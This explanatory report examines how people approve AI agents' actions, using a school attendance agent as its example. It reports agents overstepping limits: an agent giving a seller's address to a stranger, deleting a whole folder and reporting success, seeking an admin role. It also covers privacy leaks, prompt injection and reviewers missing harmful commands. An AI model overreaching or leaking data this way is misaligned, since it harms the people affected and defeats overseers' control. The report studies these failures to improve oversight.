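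Unlike single requests, a batch request can also show what the agent does not plan to do. Below the 18 messages, the software could list the 36 families the agent does not intend to contact, each with the sentence the agent counted as an explanation. The list would include the mother who did not know whether her daughter was coming in, so the officer would at least have her words on the screen before the school stopped looking for the girl.

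Plans are quicker to review but leave more details undecided. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code, so the second check can catch problems that weren't visible in the plan. An agent that sends email also needs a second check, but it has to happen before the agent sends the messages.

Wider permissions are the easiest to give by accident. Many products put an "always allow" button next to "allow", and Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do without asking. They found only two products that let users narrow these permissions later. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. AWS recommends tying each lasting permission to a specific command, resource or pattern of details, and advises against permissions that cover every future action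 of a type. Under this advice, the school could give lasting permission for absence notices in the standard wording to cleared contacts, but not for emails in general.

### How similar the products have become

Competing companies now handle approval in much the same way. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two forms of human validation. With *user confirmation*, the agent pauses, shows the person the function's name and details, and waits for a yes or no. With *return of control*, Bedrock hands the whole call to the customer's application, which can show it to a person, run its own checks, change the details or reject it. LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lets a person approve, edit or reject a call. For letters to families, editing is often the most useful option, because the officer can correct a sentence without making the agent start again. The approval should then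 apply to the edited text.

In the survey, 15 of the 21 products had some form of approval while the agent was running. Wang and colleagues read too much into this count when they call it a natural experiment and conclude that companies have learned from experience that they need people in the process. A company may also add approval requests because they are cheap to build, or because they move responsibility to the user, a complaint Ben Green made about oversight of government algorithms. The products are also less uniform than the count suggests. In one of Claude Code's modes, for example, an automatic reviewer judges actions instead of a person. Wang and colleagues also call current approval methods "broken", partly because frequent requests cause approval fatigue.

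### What the person sees

The approval screens in the survey vary widely in how much information they give. The default prompts in Manus and in ChatGPT's connections to outside services request permission for an action but give almost no context. Many coding tools show the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most office staff could not. Others explain the risk, show the text before and after a change, or give a summary that the user can expand. Wang and colleagues note that the most informative displays accompany less common kinds of approval, such as plans and file changes, while everyday requests to approve single commands show the least.

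AWS describes a request that shows only the proposed action as turning review into a formality. It wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, with the main points easy to find. A screen can follow this advice and still be short. Here are two requests for the same email:

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "The attendance agent wants to use Send Message" | Send one email outside the school; nobody can recall it |
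| Recipient | "Parent" | Mark Reed, father, m.reed@example.com. **Contact restriction on file** |
| Content | "Routine absence notice" | "Daniel is not in school this morning and we have not heard from you. Please reply with the reason." No attachments |
| Evidence | None | Tutor marked Daniel absent at 9:02; no message from the family since yesterday afternoon |
| If refused | Not stated | Daniel goes on the telephone list for 9:40 |
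| Expiry | None | 9:36, or earlier if the register or contact details change |
| Choices | Allow, Always allow, Deny | Send, Edit, Refuse all contact with this adult, Refer to safeguarding lead |

In the good request, the warning about the restriction comes from the school's records, and the agent doesn't help write it. The officer doesn't need permission to read the court order, because the warning and the option to refer the case are enough.

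If software can read the restriction in the records system, the school should also have a rule that blocks the message before anyone sees a request. The officer can then focus on emails that no rule can settle, such as a reply to an angry or grieving family. But if the court order exists only as a letter in a filing cabinet, the rule will not work, and even the good request will show Mark Reed as an ordinary first contact.

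## How often do people stop a harmful action when asked to approve it?

Even a good approval request protects Daniel's family only if the officer reads it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer stops. Researchers can't measure it by counting refusals in everyday use, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were harmful. They have to plant harmful requests and record whether people approve them.

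### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest such test. It explains a change to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which had usually asked users to approve actions one at a time. For new sessions on most subscription plans, a separate model would now review actions automatically instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

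The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

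| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if the two kinds of reviewer had made their mistakes independently. The shortfall suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise, although six is a small number, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Blocking every command that either kind of reviewer objected to would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the automatic reviewer stopped alone.

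However, these testers were answering all the requests. A person might read requests more carefully if they saw only the few that an automatic reviewer was unsure about, but the experiment did not test this.

### Would a school officer do better?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify a product decision. It also reports favourable results for the automatic reviewer from real sessions, which it analysed itself, and from staged attacks, some of which outside companies ran for it. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the automatic reviewer blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every harmful command. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed in a blog post of the same title that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He pointed out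 that the automatic reviewer still let 11% of the harmful commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

The testers had little reason to care what happened to the files, which were not their own. A developer who could lose a month's work might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It is also unclear how many could recognise a dangerous command. The announcement calls them professional testers, while the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them developers.

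Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that about one tester in seven reads every request, or that every tester reads about one request in seven. In the first case, the average would be a poor guide for a school with a single attendance officer, who might catch nearly every visible error or almost none.

For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points in their sessions. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. So some of the fall may reflect which testers were still answering requests at that point, rather than how much each person tired.

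The commands in the experiment were also technical. An attendance officer can understand an email to a parent far more easily than a line of code, so they should catch errors such as the wrong child's name more often. But the danger in the experiment was visible in the text, whereas a court order that exists only on paper would not appear in the request.

People have done better in other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants given a conventional approval prompt stopped 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%). In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people approving each action stopped 142 of 238 cases of overreach (60%). But half of the requests in the first study and 7 of every 18 in the second were harmful, and an office would soon stop using an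 agent that made harmful requests that often. Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary work in this respect, because the dangerous command came among many routine requests.

### Why users reject plans more often than actions

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. This figure alone does not show that they are careless. If 99% of the requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. The high approval rate is worrying because people in the experiment approved commands that they should have refused.

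Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than routine commands. That is probably right, but the rejection rates for plans and commands measure different things. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a routine command unless it is wrong or risky. Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often users stop harmful plans.

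There are still good reasons to expect users to scrutinize plans more closely than permission requests. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, when the user is thinking about the task and can change the plan without losing any work. It is written in ordinary language, and the user is well placed to judge whether it matches what they wanted. A permission request interrupts the work later and often concerns a technical detail. A plan also lets the user judge related steps together, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

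Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw their agents by planning work with them, setting limits beforehand, monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards. The paper describes some of this oversight as preventative because it happens before there is an error to find.

The attendance officer could use a plan in the same way. The officer might read "write to families who have not been in touch" and ask what counts as being in touch. The answer could have led to a better rule and a message to the family of the girl whose mother did not know where she was. The plan would not have helped with Mark Reed, because it contains no names.

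### How developers handle requests at work

Developers' accounts suggest that they take more care than the experiment found. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

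About three quarters of the practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which the school's agent reads every morning.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because the answers are self-reported. One interviewee stopped paying attention after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours left to deliver work, would read nothing and just test whether the result ran. A third interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so its percentages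 may not hold for developers in general and are even less likely to hold for office staff.

Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that can run almost any program. These users no longer see requests for the actions covered, so they have no chance to reject a harmful one at that step.

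*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent erasing a whole drive. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information to judge it. Six reports fall into both groups.

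Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own errors to 168, though these categories also overlap, so it would be wrong to blame most of the damage on inattentive users. The reports also don't show how often people stop harmful actions, because people post about files they lost but have much less reason to post about a harmful command they refused.

### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

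A supervisor may also have to notice a problem when no approval request points to it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 303 people who worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Each participant completed three of nine such tasks and then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

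Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual and 2.7% could say what had happened. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed to 20%, and an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the finding that few people noticed with only the general warning.

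The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the email task. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning has to interrupt people and make checking easy. In the school, a warning that names the contact restriction and holds the email would do both, while a banner saying "please review carefully" would do neither.

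Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe. Among those who missed the attack, people who had seen the reminders or alerts often reported a larger increase in trust. Technical experts noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants, at 6.8% compared with 9.6% in the group with only the general warning. The researchers suggest that experts judged the quality of the output and took the agent's process for granted. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a more technical supervisor would solve the problem.

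Supervision worked better in an experiment with agents that operate screens. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusing question about consent. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of an agent doing eight others, where they could reject what it did. They avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when they watched the agent than when they worked alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. For pre-ticked boxes, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%.

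They did this mostly by being cautious. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even if they had not identified the trick. Ending a task had no consequences for them, whereas an attendance officer who stops the run still has to contact 18 families. Their attention also narrowed. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and never saw the alternatives, and eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions.

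People seem to need a visible sign of an error to notice it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. The false entry in the girl's attendance record is the second kind of error, because it looks complete and no program reports a problem.

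### Why people approve harmful requests

When harm is rare, careful reading seems pointless. Suppose the attendance agent sends 21 messages a day for 190 school days, and 20 of the year's 3,990 messages are harmful, or about one in 200. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the officer needs about 100 minutes of checking to find each harmful message, even if they never miss one. An officer who approves everything unread is right about 199 times out of 200, and on most days gets the same results as one who reads. This may explain why people did better in the experiments with frequent harm, but those studies also used different tasks and requests, and none of them changed only how often harm occurred.

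Repeated success then turns approval into a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code in public software projects over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

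The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approval. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they consider habit the more likely explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to comment less. A reviewer can reasonably trust an agent more after months of good work, but reading less makes it harder to notice when the work gets worse.

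*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of approval fatigue, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. A rough calculation with the rates from Anthropic's experiment shows how. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, ten of them harmful. A supervisor who must review all 500 and catches 5% of the harmful ones stops 0.5 harmful actions on average. Now suppose the software refers only the 50 riskiest actions, which include six of the harmful ones. If the supervisor catches 17% of those six, that is about one on average. The supervisor stops twice as many harmful actions with a tenth of the requests, but the four harmful actions that the software did not refer go ahead without review.

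Answering this question depends on knowing which actions are risky, and people disagree about that. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some approvals that a researcher counts as missed harmful actions may therefore reflect differences of opinion. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's commands, which were meant to be plainly dangerous.

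Other requests are impossible to judge from what the screen displays. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving the command also approves whatever is in the script. Reading the screen more closely would not help with that request, or with "Send Message" to "Parent", because the person needs information that isn't there.

Requests also interrupt people who are trying to finish something else. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues missed the warnings because they were concentrating on the problem they had to solve. The attendance officer may be on the phone with a worried parent when 18 requests arrive. Answering them quickly lets the officer return to the conversation, and any harm will appear later, if at all.

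Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have developed the habit of approving requests in earlier work, but shorter sessions or regular breaks would at best have restored the early catch rate of about 17%. Making requests rarer and easier to judge might help more, although the experiment tested neither change.

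### Older research on automation

Psychologists had studied similar failures in aircraft and control rooms for decades. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, as when the officer approves the email to Mark Reed, or to miss a problem because the system did not report it, as when nobody looks for the girl.

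In one experiment, pilots received a false automatic alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Surveys in which people say they read every request may therefore be unreliable. Another study found that a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce automation bias, so two people approving the same messages at a school may not catch twice as many errors as one.

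Loss of practice, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), causes a slower decline. It is too slow to explain why testers did worse within a single session. It matters more after a year in which the agent has handled every absence, when even a well-rested officer who reads carefully may miss more harmful actions.

### Measuring one supervisor's catch rate

A school can't learn its own officer's catch rate from these studies, but it can estimate the rate by planting errors in test runs. A few successes are weak evidence, because an officer who catches only 55% of errors would still stop five out of five about one time in 20. Twenty errors spread over a term would give a better estimate, especially if some arrive on busy mornings and after many routine requests. They should include an ordinary absence notice to an adult whom the school must not contact, because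 an officer who spots every misspelled name could still approve that notice.

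## Why can steps that look harmless one at a time add up to harm?

Some harmful requests contain no visible error. For example, a message may be polite and addressed to the right person, and the agent may have permission to send it, but an earlier step added information that this person must not learn.

### How every check can pass

Suppose one of the three pupils who reach ten days of absence is Ella, whose parents live apart. Her father is allowed to receive ordinary attendance letters, so he is on the school's list of cleared contacts. According to a confidential welfare note in Ella's record, she and her mother have moved to Northfield, and her father must not find out where they are. The officer has asked the agent to put a short summary of the absences in each meeting invitation.

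| What the agent does | What the software checks | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Opens Ella's record, including the welfare note | May this account read pupil records? Yes | What the agent will do with the note |
| Summarises the absences: "Ella has missed four days since moving to Northfield" | Nothing, because the model generates the text without a tool call | Whether the summary contains anything private |
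| Emails the summary to both parents | May this account send email, and are both addresses cleared? Yes | Where the text came from |

Ella's father now knows which town to look in. The attendance system recorded the agent opening the note, and the mail service recorded the email, but neither record links the note to the email. That link exists only in the model's input, where no app checks permissions.

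Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative authorization failure*, in which an action permitted on its own completes a workflow the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file would give the auditor more than the totals. Hossain and colleagues contrast this with a *local* violation, which is evident from the proposed call itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

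Apps that each pass vetting before they are connected can still cause harm when an agent uses them together. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a database reader and a project-management tool that both pass, because neither one can both access sensitive data and send it outside. The danger appears only when an agent uses one after the other. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same failure "permission laundering" and notes that it can happen in ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

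Harm of this kind has at least four causes, and several can be at work in the same task.

### Private data in a wider setting

Ella's email moves information from a private setting into a wider one. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. The theory describes each movement by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms for passing it on. Ella's mother told the school about Northfield so that staff could keep Ella safe. Although the email is accurate, it breaks those terms.

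In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) identify three ways agents make this mistake. An agent may send the protected fact itself, or more detail than the task requires. It may use a channel with too wide an audience, such as a calendar description or a group thread. It may also leave the fact out but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it. If the invitation offered a late meeting because of "the 40-minute bus journey", Ella's father might be able to guess the town, and a filter searching outgoing mail for place names would find nothing.

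These leaks can be easy to miss when the agent completes the user's task. In a pilot test of one agent, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures, 67 of them in steps where the agent had completed the task. For example, when a user asked for a meeting to dismiss an employee, the agent revealed a covert investigation to the employee.

Developers mostly try to prevent such leaks by adding privacy instructions to the agent's prompt, according to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026). When Staab and colleagues tried a basic privacy instruction, it changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Their own system makes the agent work out the data's source and purpose, and what the recipient could infer, before it sends anything. This raised the share of task sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 points.

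*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in apps such as Gmail, Google Docs and Slack. The agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, but leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of them, depending on the agent. They leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time, so they seem to protect obviously sensitive data but miss data that is sensitive only in context. Of the privacy laws in the test, the agents most often violated FERPA, the US law on education records. However, Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to invite leaks and kept only those in which another agent had already leaked something. The results are useful for comparing agents, but a school's agent would probably leak much less often in routine work.

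Information can also leak within an organisation. *CI-Work* (2026) found that models generally leaked more when communicating within a company than with outsiders. The school's agent might keep Ella's welfare note out of a letter but copy it into a calendar entry that all staff can open.

### Small actions, repeated many times

Some actions matter only because an agent repeats them. Suppose the school's welfare team follows up any pupil with five unexplained absences in a term, and the agent records an absence as explained when the message says only "she won't be in today". Each entry keeps one day out of the count, and hardly anyone would bother to correct it. By the end of the term, a child who has almost stopped coming to school may still have fewer than five unexplained absences.

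Repetition also makes rare errors likely. In the main test by Staab and colleagues, agents worked through sequences of about six tasks. Depending on the model, they avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual steps, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This is close to what one would expect if the risk at each step were independent, since 0.681⁶ is about 10% and 0.895⁶ is about 51%.

Plain absence notices should be much safer than those tasks. But even if only one message in 200 is harmful, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of a day's 21 messages is harmful, and about a 41% chance for a week's 105 messages.

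For the same reason, one successful trial is weak evidence that a task is safe. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than on the first run.

### Overreach with valid permissions

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

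Robb had given Muse standing permission to send Marketplace messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, 2026). When the incident was first reported, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one it already had (Sood, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, 2026). On Robb's account, a single permission covered haggling over a price, giving out an address and inviting a stranger to his home, because Muse did all of these by message. Each message also followed naturally from the one before.

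Yan distinguishes *action overreach*, such as calling an airport when nobody asked for a call, from *data overreach*, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The agent in Ella's case may have committed data overreach when it opened the welfare note, because a summary of her absences needed only the dates and the recorded reasons. The officer sees the request to send the email only after the agent has opened the note.

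Users rarely list everything an agent must not do, so the agent has to infer the limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes the only copy of important login credentials.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of overreach. Each task was run with four models, in three kinds of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort, making 6,864 runs in all. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

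In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the researchers planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A school that worries only about attackers would therefore miss much of the problem. Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overreach. The simulated user also always knew the task's limits, which a busy officer may not. The 19.2% figure comes from tasks modelled on known failures, so the rate in everyday work could be very different.

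### Instructions in incoming mail and files

Prompt injection, in which a model treats incoming text as an instruction, can start a harmful sequence even when the supervisor makes no mistake. In the invoice example, the agent copies the raw rows because it follows instructions in a supplier's note. The user then sees an ordinary request to send a file to the auditor.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that filtering out malicious text treats only the symptom. The text's writer can't access the school's records, but the agent can, so the school also needs to consider what outside text could cause the agent to do. A hostile message can do limited damage if the agent can read only the register and write only to cleared contacts, but the same message could leak a child's welfare notes if the agent can also read those notes and email any address. Each of those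 added permissions might seem reasonable to an administrator who grants them months apart.

Researchers have begun to track where information comes from, how it moves, and whether it is allowed to influence a sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, traces the idea back to older methods of controlling how information flows in computer systems. In the school, such tracking could warn the officer that the recipient's address came from an incoming email and is not in the school's records.

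### What the approval request would have to show

The officer could see the harm in Ella's email only if the request showed where the data came from, who would receive it, and what earlier steps had made possible. An earlier step can change who receives something. Suppose the agent shares a folder with both parents on Monday for the meeting papers, then saves Ella's summary there on Thursday. Saving a file looks like an internal action, but because the folder is shared, it gives her father access to the summary.

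Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen to make such connections visible. It quotes the user's original restriction and identifies the exact action, using records that the agent cannot alter. Directly above the decision buttons, it states the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence as gaps. For Ella's email, it might look like this:

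| Part of the request | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Restriction | "Ella's father must not find out where she is staying" |
| Action | Email this summary to Ella's mother and father, with the full text |
| Sources | Attendance register; **confidential welfare note** |
| Combined effect | Text based on the welfare note would go to Ella's father |
| Missing evidence | None |

The researchers tested the idea with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

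| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

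Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence also helped. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The new design showed no advantage in the cases that are hardest to piece together, where the harm depended on a link across several steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

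Only 20 people used each screen, and they were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The statements of combined effect were also correct, so the study did not test whether people would notice a wrong one. If the tracking software missed the welfare note, a reassuring summary might make the officer less likely to check.

In a separate test, the tracking software detected 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked every action it judged to be a violation or could not assess, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% with one small model, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. These results involved no human reviewer, which suggests that much of the value comes from the tracking itself.

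### What the remedy costs

Fuller requests take longer to read. At the median times in the experiment, the officer would need about 12 minutes to review the morning's 21 messages and invitations, compared with about six using short descriptions. Participants also rated the work as much more demanding and refused harmless requests slightly more often. On a busy morning, fuller requests could worsen approval fatigue.

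Asking users to confirm actions more often can leave more tasks unfinished. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one model completed 94 of 234 tasks without any defence but only 7 of 27 when a simulated user had to confirm its actions. Tracking the data let most tasks finish.

Tracking has to be cautious, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a model used. In *ChainCaps*, each piece of data has a list of permitted destinations, and anything the agent makes from several pieces can go only to destinations on all of their lists. Suppose Ella's absence dates may go to staff and both parents, but her welfare note may go only to the safeguarding lead. A summary based on both may go only to the safeguarding lead, so the software would block the email to her father. It would also block the email to her mother, who already knows everything in it, unless someone authorised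 an exception.

This approach reduced the rate of successful attacks from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, while agents still completed at least 96% of harmless tasks. But the restrictions can also block harmless work. Once the agent has read Ella's note, the software may block invitations to the other two families because the text of those invitations comes from the same session. When Jiang and colleagues started a fresh session for each task, wrongly blocked work fell from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult harmless cases. The school could likewise handle each pupil in a separate session.

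Someone also has to describe what each tool reads and where its output may go. *ChainCaps* blocked every attack in one test when experts wrote these descriptions, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the naive descriptions also let agents complete only half of the harmless work. It argues that such errors matter more as an organisation connects more tools, since one bad description may be enough to open a route for an attack.

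Many apps do not provide the records needed for tracking. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the event record, their software detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Tracking information is also hard when the text has been rewritten. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports a tracker that scored 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system, on a measure combining missed flows and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. However, the tracker analyses a run only after the run has finished, which would be too late for Ella's email.

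In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems and tried five commercial agents. Several research systems controlled the flow of data, but the commercial agents relied mostly on frequent approval requests or on automatic review that users could barely inspect. Michael and Roesner could not examine the commercial agents' internal software, and these products change quickly.

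A school without tracking can still keep private data separate from outgoing messages. If the agent that writes to families cannot open welfare notes, it cannot put their contents in a letter. But it would also lack information that might make some letters more considerate, so a staff member who knows the family would have to write those.

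## Which actions should wait for a person?

The attendance officer probably won't read all 71 of the morning's messages and changes carefully, so the school has to choose which ones the officer should review.

### Properties that raise the stakes

An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects with little effort or expense. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an action as reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a family fails this test even if someone can delete it later. Undoing a change can also do damage. When the researchers restored a saved copy of a file, they erased whatever a colleague had added since the copy was made.

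Some effects remain after a correction. If the officer corrects the girl's absence record at five o'clock, the school has still gone all day without looking for her.

An action does more harm when it affects more people, and agents do not reliably pause when that number is large. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model whose instructions escalated from archiving one file to deleting everything in a folder. The model deleted it all without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another case, a model sent an internal analysis to the public. Both models were following their instructions, but a careful colleague would have questioned those instructions.

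Actions are often riskier when they involve both sensitive data and outside recipients. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists access to sensitive data and external systems among the factors that make an agent's errors more serious. It adds that access to external systems also makes errors more likely because it exposes the agent to prompt injection.

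Some actions are decisions about a person, such as when a school's agent refers a pupil's family to a welfare service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human review as compulsory for decisions with legal effects on a person, whatever the review costs. Organisations have reason to review other decisions about people too, because they can underestimate the harm of a mistake. Most of the harm from a wrong referral falls on the pupil, and a school that considers only its own losses will overlook it.

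An action that widens an agent's permissions makes all its later actions riskier. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. In a school office, such a change can look like ordinary data entry. If the agent may write only to cleared contacts, replacing a parent's email address with one from an incoming message lets it write to someone new.

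### Weighing a review against its cost

In decision theory, it is worth seeking information only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this principle to agents that must choose between asking the user a question and acting on a guess. For approval requests, the calculation also has to allow for reviewers who miss harmful actions or refuse good ones. The school should ask for approval when:

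**p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the proposed action is harmful |
| h | The catch rate, or the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action |
| L | The loss if a harmful action goes ahead |
| c | The cost of the review, including any cost of delay |
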